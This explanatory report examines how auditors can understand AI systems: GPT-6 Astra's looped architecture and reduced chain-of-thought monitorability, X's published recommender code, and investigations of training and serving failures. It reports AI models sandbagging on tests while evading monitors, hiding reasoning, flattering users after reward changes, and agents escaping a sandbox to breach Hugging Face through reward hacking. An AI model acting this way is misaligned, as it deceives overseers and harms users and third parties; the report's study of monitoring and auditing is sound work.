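The figure does not identify the design, however. OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture secret when it released the model in 2023, so outsiders have only a ratio to an unknown number. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 had the 60 layers and the depth of 5,160 from the worked example above. Twice that depth, 10,320, could come from 120 ordinary layers of the same kind, 60 layers run twice, or 30 layers run four times. Whoever runs the 30-layer model could try eight loops instead of four, for a depth of 20,640, whereas deepening the 120-layer model would require building a new one.

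In reply to Pachocki, Greenblatt first asked whether OpenAI could deploy Astra at a much higher depth, perhaps after a tiny amount of extra training, and get better performance. Published looped models vary in how they perform with more loops, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-compiled survey of them. In one design with 318 million parameters, performance fell between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. The 3.5-billion-parameter research model mentioned earlier still worked at 64 loops, after training on an average of 32. Whether Astra would work at higher depth therefore depends largely on the range of loop counts used in training, which can't be determined from Pachocki's figure.

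Greenblatt also asked whether Astra's ability to reason without writing had jumped. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the difficulty of the mathematics competition problems Astra could solve in a single forward pass. It measured difficulty as a "time horizon", which is roughly how long a person takes to solve problems of which the model solves half. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. OpenAI's own tests with reasoning switched off also showed that Astra could do a much wider range of tasks.

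Pachocki's statement about depth is too loose to rule out extra depth alone as the cause of the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. Earlier research cited in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that this time horizon doubles when the number of layers is multiplied by 1.3. The jump is about 3.1 doublings, so Astra would have to be about 2.3 times (1.3 to the power of 3.1) as deep as GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki's statement allows this, because one model could have half GPT-4's depth and another twice GPT-4's depth, a fourfold difference. However, the rule comes from comparisons of open models that also differ in other ways, and the post's author expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

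Greenblatt's remaining question was whether the design encourages OpenAI to add far more depth in future models. The published evidence is mixed. The largest looped model in the survey, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two loops, and for a given amount of computation, developers have usually gained more from extra parameters than from extra loops. But a developer can save computation by training a looped model with few loops and adding more later, whereas a deeper ordinary network is slower and needs more computation from the start. Kahn cites studies in which looping cut computing needs by 50% to 90%, which would be a strong incentive. Looping doesn't always save that much computation, however, and in Nanbeige it mainly reduces the number of stored weights.

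### How well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning

OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability both with and without encouraging it to hide. For the tests without encouragement, OpenAI mostly used the suite from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In these tests, a second model, the monitor, tries to infer something about how Astra handled a task, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The score is essentially the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

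When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI traces most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, but it persisted in tests of destructive actions and in health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those tests, the added information changed Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them on other grounds, which made the influence hard to see.

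A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on its predecessor. Some of that improvement is real, because Astra's final answers more often cited the hint it had used, but some is not. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. When the monitor could see everything, it still did significantly worse on Astra at most output lengths.

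Further tests measured whether the model could shape its reasoning text on request, such as by avoiding certain words. Researchers call this controllability, and a low value is reassuring. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In the UK institute's version of the test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but control was much weaker over longer stretches of reasoning.

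The most serious result for auditors concerns sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but under 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring system, which also sees actions, caught almost none of either model's errors on these questions. A deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably, which weakens any capability test that assumes the model is performing as well as it can.

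Sabotage was easier to catch because it leaves traces in the model's actions. Astra often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that OpenAI built for the test and gave the full record. The production system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

The system card shows that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability declined in ordinary tests as well as in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the decline too narrowly, basing it only on the evasion tests. In another experiment, merely telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning made it write substantially less while carrying out a forbidden action that the testers had requested.

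OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. It gave the model a programming job alongside secret mathematics problems, chosen because Astra normally needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve them. Astra solved some, but a monitor with the full record always detected this. One would expect this result from a model whose depth is still limited, and it is the best behavioural support for Pachocki's reassurance. However, it covers only reasoning that is itself incriminating, so a model could still use innocent-looking notes to help with a task it was concealing.

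### Fewer unwanted outcomes

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model on the same day that it reported lower monitorability. The launch announcement gives the rate of unwanted outcomes on an internal computer-use benchmark of tasks OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour. The system card gives different figures for tests in simulated workplace applications such as email and sales software.

| Test and conditions | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
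|---|---|---|
| Launch benchmark, no extra safeguards | 2.4% | 22.0% |
| Launch benchmark, second model reviews actions | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| System card, no confirmation policy | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| System card, with the default confirmation policy | 3.0% | 8.0% |

OpenAI says it used a simpler research setup for the launch comparison so it could include other companies' models, and that this can change the error rates. Astra does better in every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the surrounding software. On the launch benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate is about nine times Astra's without safeguards and about 2.4 times with a reviewer. An auditor who saw only the first row would overestimate the difference users are likely to see.

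A model can misbehave less and still be harder to monitor, because the two tests measure different things. The rate of misbehaviour that nobody notices is

undetected rate = misbehaviour rate × (1 − share detected).

Undetected bad outcomes matter most to an overseer, and on that measure Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the launch benchmark could disappear. For example, if monitors caught 95% of Sol's bad outcomes and 50% of Astra's, the undetected rates would be 22.0% × 0.05 = 1.1% for Sol and 2.4% × 0.5 = 1.2% for Astra. These detection rates are hypothetical.

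Lower monitorability also makes some of the evidence of good behaviour less reliable. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with both models and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified these cases by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less of its misbehaviour, that could explain some of the difference. Testers can check whether a model made an unauthorised purchase in a test environment without relying on its chain of thought.

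Astra also mentions more often than its predecessor that it may be in a test. In the replayed tasks, OpenAI found such remarks in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of its predecessor's. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had three days with a near-final version, saw them in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not consider the low rates substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

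### Why did monitorability fall?

In its launch announcement, OpenAI explains this behaviour by saying that Astra has more control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and needs fewer written steps. Those abilities could have come from the architecture, pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text) or later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural differences do not explain the change in controllability. The claim is narrower than it may sound. Most of the decline in the ordinary tests came from shorter chains of thought, and extra depth could shorten them by letting the model do more before it writes. OpenAI also reports that controllability rises with the ability to work without written reasoning, which extra depth would be expected to improve, so the correlation does not count against depth. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher,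 claims more broadly that architecture did not cause the drop in monitorability, but the card's section on monitorability contains no experiment that varies the architecture.

Pretraining has better published support as an explanation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (a different group from the one that tested the Ouro models) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. This trend across many models suggests that a decline in monitorability can be explained without any special feature of Astra. Astra's architecture may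 still have contributed, and other developers also keep their architectures secret.

The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to judge. In earlier research, OpenAI found that larger models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought and that further training after pretraining quickly reduced this control. Astra's control instead increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the content of the chain of thought directly, but it is still investigating. Training may still have affected the chain of thought indirectly, for example if it rewarded short answers or polished messages and the habit spread to the reasoning.

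Controllability is also an imperfect guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction the models had to follow and the monitoring test. The reason Astra controls its text so well may therefore not fully explain the monitoring decline.

The basic difficulty is that OpenAI changed several things between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The system card mentions changes to pretraining data and to grading during reinforcement learning, and the architecture may have changed as well. Comparing the two models gives only the combined effect:

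total change = architecture + pretraining + later training + interactions between them.

A single overall result cannot separate the effect of looping from the effects of other factors. OpenAI could learn more by training two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, or by running Astra itself at several loop counts if its design allows. Wang and colleagues varied the loop count in the small Ouro models. Their results show that looping can lower monitorability, but not how large the effect is in a model like Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, but comparing it with GPT-6 Astra would isolate the effect of the architecture only if the training had stayed the same.

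### Verifying depth without seeing the design

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) described how companies could make statements like Pachocki's checkable. Companies would regularly report the approximate opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, and an outside evaluator would verify the reports. "Near-frontier" means at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It includes prototypes used only inside the company, so a developer could not omit a deep experimental model just because customers had no access to it.

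Redwood suggests that an evaluator could rely on interviews with employees, combined with a way for staff to tell the evaluator about false statements, without seeing the architecture. This seems workable for coarse facts. Many engineers would know whether a model loops its layers or whether agents exchange activations instead of text, and a company would find it hard to get them all to give the same false account. Interviews are less suited to details such as how the loops share their cache, which can change the depth enormously. Only a few specialists may understand such details, so someone would have to read the code to check them.

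Redwood asks for the largest depth among models in real use and for the depth of typical models. Companies would apply the same method to open models, so outsiders could interpret these figures more easily than a comparison with GPT-4, whose details are secret. The figures might not answer Greenblatt's question about loops that OpenAI could add later, so an evaluator would also have to ask for the highest loop count at which the model still performs well.

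Because depth is only a proxy, Redwood Research also wants companies to measure whether a new design increases ability without written reasoning faster than it increases overall ability. It wants them to show outside experts unredacted results from monitorability tests, including tests in which researchers train a model to conceal its reasoning, and to publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes reporting on the monitoring process itself. It lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, such as the monitor catching harm, and gives an indicator for each. When several indicators deteriorate, the earliest failed condition shows where monitoring first broke down. These reports could reveal a decline like Astra's even if training caused it and depth had not changed.

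Redwood acknowledges that its plan would require companies to share some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies this. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had argued during the Astra dispute that publishing technical methods speeds their spread to other developers, so disclosure should require a very strong justification. Reporting a depth figure without disclosing the design behind it would partly address his objection.

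OpenAI made two promises around the time of the release, before Redwood's proposal. According to Kahn, Pachocki said the company would share more about Astra's architecture. In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The card does not give the limit, so an auditor could not tell from it whether a later model had crossed that limit.

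## X's published recommender code in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI disclosed one ratio about Astra's design. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has disclosed much more by publishing the source code of its recommender, the system that picks posts for each user's "For You" feed. It first published the code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. It then rebuilt the recommender around a transformer derived from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI, and published the new codebase in January 2026. The two releases show how the amount a reader can learn from published code depends on the system's design.

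### How the 2023 recommender chose tweets

Twitter described a pipeline with three main stages. The first, candidate sourcing, gathered tweets that the user might want to see. According to igorbrigadir's guide to the code on GitHub, this stage collected about 1,500 tweets, half from accounts the user followed and half from accounts they did not.

The second stage ranked the 1,500 candidate tweets. According to *X Algorithm System Diagram*, a post on a personal blog, a fast model cut them to about 500, and a neural network called the Heavy Ranker scored those that remained. The Heavy Ranker used about 6,000 features, which are measured facts about a tweet, its author and the user.

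In the third stage, hand-written rules removed tweets the user had already seen and tweets from blocked accounts, and stopped any one author from filling the feed. A service called Home Mixer connected the stages.

The Heavy Ranker predicted how likely the user was to do various things with a tweet, such as liking it or replying. The software then combined the predictions:

score = Σ (multiplier for action i × predicted probability of action i).

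These multipliers, which programmers often call "weights", are a short list of settings that people chose, unlike the millions of weights the ranker learned in training. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found them in a readme file. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a like counted for half a retweet, a reply counted for 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted for 75.

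Suppose the ranker makes these predictions for one user and two tweets, a holiday photo and a provocative opinion:

| Action | Multiplier | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Opinion: probability | Opinion: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 27 | 0.2% | 0.054 | 1% | 0.270 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.05% | 0.038 | 0.1% | 0.075 |
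| Total | | | 0.152 | | 0.370 |

The opinion scores more than twice as high, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. The full formula had other terms, including penalties for predicted complaints. By 5 April the readme listed the weight for a reply as 13.5 instead of 27. With that weight, the opinion would still score higher, at 0.235 to 0.125.

A reader could therefore see a value judgement written as a number and object to it, as with Facebook's fivefold weighting of emoji reactions. But the probabilities came from the trained ranker, so nobody outside Twitter could calculate the score of a real tweet.

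### What readers of the 2023 code found

The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. An analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, explained that the effect on reach depends on the user and the tweet. It called it completely incorrect to read the multiplier as two to four times as many views, as many people had. In the example, if the author of the holiday photo subscribes, doubling the photo's score raises it to 0.304, which still ranks below the opinion, while quadrupling it raises it to 0.608, which ranks above. Only Twitter could know the average effect, and only if it had run the experiment.

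Readers also found labels that marked whether a tweet's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's staff said the labels were used only for internal statistics, and the company soon deleted them from the public code. The labels were good evidence that Twitter tracked how these groups fared, but the repository did not include the statistics that would show the results.

Twitter also withheld its data, configurations, advertising code and the trust-and-safety components that limit harmful content, according to igorbrigadir. CSMaP noted that the model weights were missing. People learned about the multipliers and the subscriber boost from the release, so the technologist Anil Dash seems too harsh in calling it "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (quoted by Fortune, 2023). But both were written rules or settings, and nobody learned anything comparable about the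 trained ranker.

### What X published in 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new recommender within seven days and to update the code every four weeks, PPC Land reported. X released it later that month. The system has two main parts, Thunder, which fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix, which searches for posts from everyone else and then ranks both groups with a Grok-based transformer. The transformer takes in the user's history of likes, replies and other actions and predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a post. The post's score is still calculated by multiplying each probability by a set number and adding the results.

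The first release was small, with about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, according to Paul in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. It came without a trained model. Lazzaroni, a researcher who builds simulated social networks to test other ways of recommending posts, told Dataconomy that the code was inadequate for this work without one. Another researcher, Foroughifar, pointed out that bias in the training data could persist whatever the code looked like.

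X has since filled many of the gaps:

| Release in 2026 | What X published | What X still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| January | Pipeline, scoring formula, network architecture | Multipliers, any trained model |
| May | A small trained Phoenix model, content classifiers, code that places adverts | Multipliers, the full-size trained model |
| August | Multipliers, visibility filters, spam scoring, training code, synthetic data | Weights of the live model, user data, classifier prompts, the advertising auction, some thresholds |

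The May update added more than 18,000 lines. Bessi, who writes a machine learning newsletter, described it as the step from an "open source dump" to a "runnable system". The update includes a small model with two layers and four attention heads. Researchers can use it to check how the stages fit together, but its rankings are weak evidence about the much larger model that X trained separately.

The August release included the settings readers had wanted most. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists multipliers of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link to share it. The negative multipliers are far larger in magnitude: −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

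With these numbers and the same predictions as before, the holiday photo scores 0.050 + 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.070 and the provocative opinion scores 0.015 + 0.010 + 0.050 = 0.075. Antipov's list has no separate term for replies that the author answers. The opinion's large lead has almost disappeared because a reply is now worth 10 likes instead of 54. An outsider can establish this change in X's priorities from the code alone.

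Some people also misread the same list. The multiplier for a report is 468 times the size of the one for a like (234 against 0.5), so they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added an explanation that the multipliers apply to the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act, not to counts of actions, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. These readers had the correct multipliers but badly misjudged the behaviour because they did not know the typical size of the model's predictions.

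X keeps changing the settings. Peter Mick, who reads each release with the help of Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the December update moved the "not interested" multiplier to −55.72, from −43.2 in August. The multiplier for a like is now 0.708, up from the 0.5 that Antipov reported. Measured in likes, the penalty has therefore fallen slightly since August, from 86.4 to 78.7, although Mick presents the new "not interested" multiplier as a heavier penalty.

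### How many written rules the model replaced

X (2026) claims in the repository's readme to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Musk had called the feed "purely AI", according to Social Media Today. X has not published a count of the rules it removed. The nearest available figure is the old ranker's 6,000 features, but features are inputs, not rules, so this figure can't be used as a count of the rules the model replaced.

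The change was also less complete than X's wording suggests. The Heavy Ranker was already a neural network, so learned weights decided much of the ranking in 2023. And the August code contains plenty of written rules:

- Each further post by the same author gets half the previous multiplier, down to a minimum of 0.25.
- Posts from accounts the user does not follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75.
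- A boost for new authors lifts some posts with few views towards the 15th or 16th place in the feed.
- Filters drop posts older than 48 hours, and safety labels can hide a post from strangers while followers still see it.

The choice of which facts about a user and a post matter did move into the weights. Engineers of the old system had to define each feature in code, where readers found other oddities of the 2023 system and could have found a feature that singled out, say, small newspapers. Phoenix receives a history of actions and learns which patterns predict the next one. If it has learned to rank small newspapers lower, no line of code mentions them. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* quotes the researcher Gregor Wiedemann, who considers the transformer version less transparent than the earlier code for similar reasons.

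The code still shows the system's objectives, what information it uses and which posts it excludes. X disclosed more about these exclusions in August 2026 than Twitter had in 2023, when it kept its trust-and-safety code closed. Knowing the inputs can also rule out some explanations. In the May version, Phoenix identifies posts, authors and users by hashed codes and does not take the text of a post as input. A slant in its ranking would therefore have to come from patterns in who engages with what. A slant based on wording would have to enter elsewhere, such as through the separate classifiers that do process the content of posts.

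### Experiments on the live feed

A reader of the 2023 multipliers might have guessed that angry political tweets would do well, since they attract replies. Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured whether they did in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023, shortly before the code came out, they recruited 806 Twitter users. They collected about ten tweets from each user's personalised feed and about ten that the user would have seen in a feed of the newest tweets from followed accounts. The users then answered questions about the tweets.

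Of the political tweets in the personalised feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The shares expressing hostility towards the other political side were 46% and 38%. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the recommender had picked for them.

This measurement covers the whole recommender, so it does not show which part was responsible. Only the personalised feed included tweets from strangers, so candidate sourcing, as well as the reply multiplier, may have contributed. Twitter could have separated the two effects by changing the multiplier for a random group of users, but outsiders could not separate them even with the code.

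Studying the feed's political slant required a different design, because the question was how the feed affects people over time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction on several topics, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm showed people more conservative content, which led some to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off. The result depends on how users respond as well as on the software, so auditors could not have found it even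 from the full model weights.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) trace the feed's conflict with users' values to engagement. If they are right, the cause is an objective that X has published, and auditors who search for a hidden rule would miss it.

Milli's and Gauthier's groups both ran their experiments on the older recommender. Auditors cannot assume that the results apply to Phoenix, which has a different ranker and a much lower reply multiplier.

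### Whether the published code is the code in use

All of this reading assumes that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to open the company's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Earlier offers of transparency had fallen short, as Hutchinson noted at the time in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026), so there was reason for caution. No outside reviewer appears to have published such a check yet.

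In December, Mick found that X had added labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note that predicted replies to such posts would not count in the ranking. But the public code did not include the final switch that would put this into effect. Mick thinks the switch is probably on, because looking up the labels of 200 posts for every feed would otherwise be pointless. The inference is sensible, but predicted replies are one of the most heavily weighted signals in the formula, and only someone with access to X's servers could confirm it.

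A tool called Under the Hood, released with the August code, gives some users limited information about the live system. They can download a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month, which could help them find out why a post stopped reaching strangers. Social Media Today quotes X's hope that people will be able to judge "whether the system is fair". But judging fairness requires comparing users, so a researcher would need these records from many accounts, preferably ones that X had not selected. X limited the first trial to a random group of eligible accounts at least a year old.

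The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, has asked X for more than its published code. In January 2025 it told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it, and to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year. It also requested access to some of X's commercial data interfaces so that it could examine directly how content spreads. In January 2026, the month X published the Phoenix code, the Commission extended its investigation to cover the switch to a Grok-based recommender.

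## Failures traced to training code, prompts and serving software

Readers of X's code had to start from a multiplier or a filter and guess what people would see. Developers who investigate a failure already know what went wrong, and can look for the cause in the code, settings, logs and model. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published several such investigations, covering faults in training, serving software and the instructions their models received.

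Auditors usually examine a system before it fails, so it matters whether a careful reader of the same records could have predicted these failures. Predicting a failure requires finding the fault and working out how it will affect the model's behaviour. Several of these faults were fairly easy to find, but their effects were much harder to predict.

### A reward for pleasing users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to how the company combined its reward signals.

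OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several reward signals with different weights. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

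Some invented numbers show how a modest extra reward can tip the balance. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight b, then

total = (1 − b) × primary score + b × approval score.

At b = 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.71 and the flattering answer 0.69, but at b = 0.4 the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68 and training pushes the model towards flattery. The two answers score the same at b = 1/3. An auditor could read b in the training settings but would also need the typical scores to work out which answer training favours, just as readers of X's multipliers needed the typical probabilities.

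A reader of the reward definition could have predicted the direction of the change, though not its size. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in GPT-4o for some time. But OpenAI had no test specifically tracking sycophancy before launch. Results from the standard evaluations and a small user trial were generally good. OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they are a poor check on a model newly trained to earn those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later admitted that this was a mistake.

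The rollback shows that something in the update caused the flattery, but it removed all three changes at once. OpenAI reports no retraining that would separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the case for blaming the new reward rests on the judgement of people who knew the system well.

On the Sunday night before the rollback, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. A tester who used ChatGPT the next morning might therefore have seen milder behaviour than training had produced. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists both system prompts and training techniques among the things the company planned to change.

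### Rewards for getting round the task

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious, and OpenAI traced it partly to training too. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers. In its August technical report, OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning earning a score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

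Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

OpenAI searched for the source of the behaviour in the chains of thought, actions and outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to make a post show a particular time, but its interface had no control for setting the time. The agent took over the machine it was running on and changed the time, and training rewarded this as well. The rate of such out-of-bounds probing increased over one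 of the training runs behind the main model in the attack.

The transcripts and rewards together were the decisive record in this case. A reader of the scoring code could have pointed out in advance that a rule comparing a submission with the original will reward a perfect copy, and could have looked for tasks with no legitimate solution. Finding all of those tasks would have been harder. OpenAI says that, at the scale of its training, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable as intended. A loophole also affects the model only if the model is capable enough to find it.

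The logs contained much more specific warnings than the code. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in the same hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the public internet again. OpenAI now says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it tested this on an incident it already understood.

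OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the rewarded loopholes, so the rising rate is only suggestive evidence that they caused the behaviour. Anthropic came closer to testing the cause when it built a simplified simulation of the attack and ran eight of its production models in it. None attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks attacked it in 38% of runs, against 0% for the ordinary Opus 4.8. Rewarding such exploits can evidently produce this behaviour. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research could use their outside investigation to examine whether it did so at OpenAI, where nobody rewarded the exploits on purpose.

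### Reward code that could read the reasoning

A fault in training code may have no visible symptom. Anthropic generally tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, because doing so may teach the model to leave out incriminating reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office work, the use of graphical interfaces and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

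No user complaint led to this discovery, and a reader of the right record could have made it earlier. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that checking 100 random samples of the exact text the reward code received would probably have been enough. If a share q of episodes is faulty, the chance that n random samples include at least one of them is

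1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If an error affects 8% of samples, a check of 100 samples has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected sample. Rare errors are much harder to catch this way. A previous error in the training of Opus 4.6 exposed the chain of thought in under 0.01% of samples, so 100 samples would have had at most about a 1% chance of including one. For rare errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test in which a program changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that one person should have been able to notice the larger error in a few hours, provided they knew the chain of thought was not supposed to be there.

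Predicting the error's effect on the model is much harder, and Anthropic could not determine it even afterwards. It says the error may plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. In a test where a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in runs with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Both the error and greater general ability could have contributed to the rise. A comparison with Opus 4.6 cannot separate them because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's training does make its models write down less of their reasoning, but mainly for reasons other than this error. For example, Claude sometimes thinks in its final output, which the reward code is supposed to read.

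The same document reports that Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions to get past obstacles in early internal use. Training monitors had already detected loosely similar reward hacking, but Anthropic was unsure how this would carry over to real work. Anthropic attributes the recklessness mainly to training that generalised in an unintended way, which it would not expect to see directly in the training data. Poor detection is probably not the main explanation, because when Anthropic tested its monitors on a varied set of realistic reward hacks, they caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe warning.

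### Three faults in the servers

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude had got worse. The complaints looked at first like normal variation, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs.

| Fault | Symptom | Cause | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Worse answers | Some requests went to servers set up for a coming one-million-token context | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
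| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | A misconfiguration gave unlikely tokens a high probability | Three models, for between four and nine days |
| Token selection | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out | A code change exposed a flaw in a compiler | Confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected for two other models |

About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. An auditor could easily have missed the fault, because at first only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. At that rate, there was only a one-in-three chance that at least one of 50 independent test requests would reach a wrong server. Anthropic's evaluations also missed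 the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

An auditor who compared the routing rules with the list of servers might have found the first bug before any user did. They might also have found the second by reading the server settings, but only if they knew how the setting interacted with a speed optimisation.

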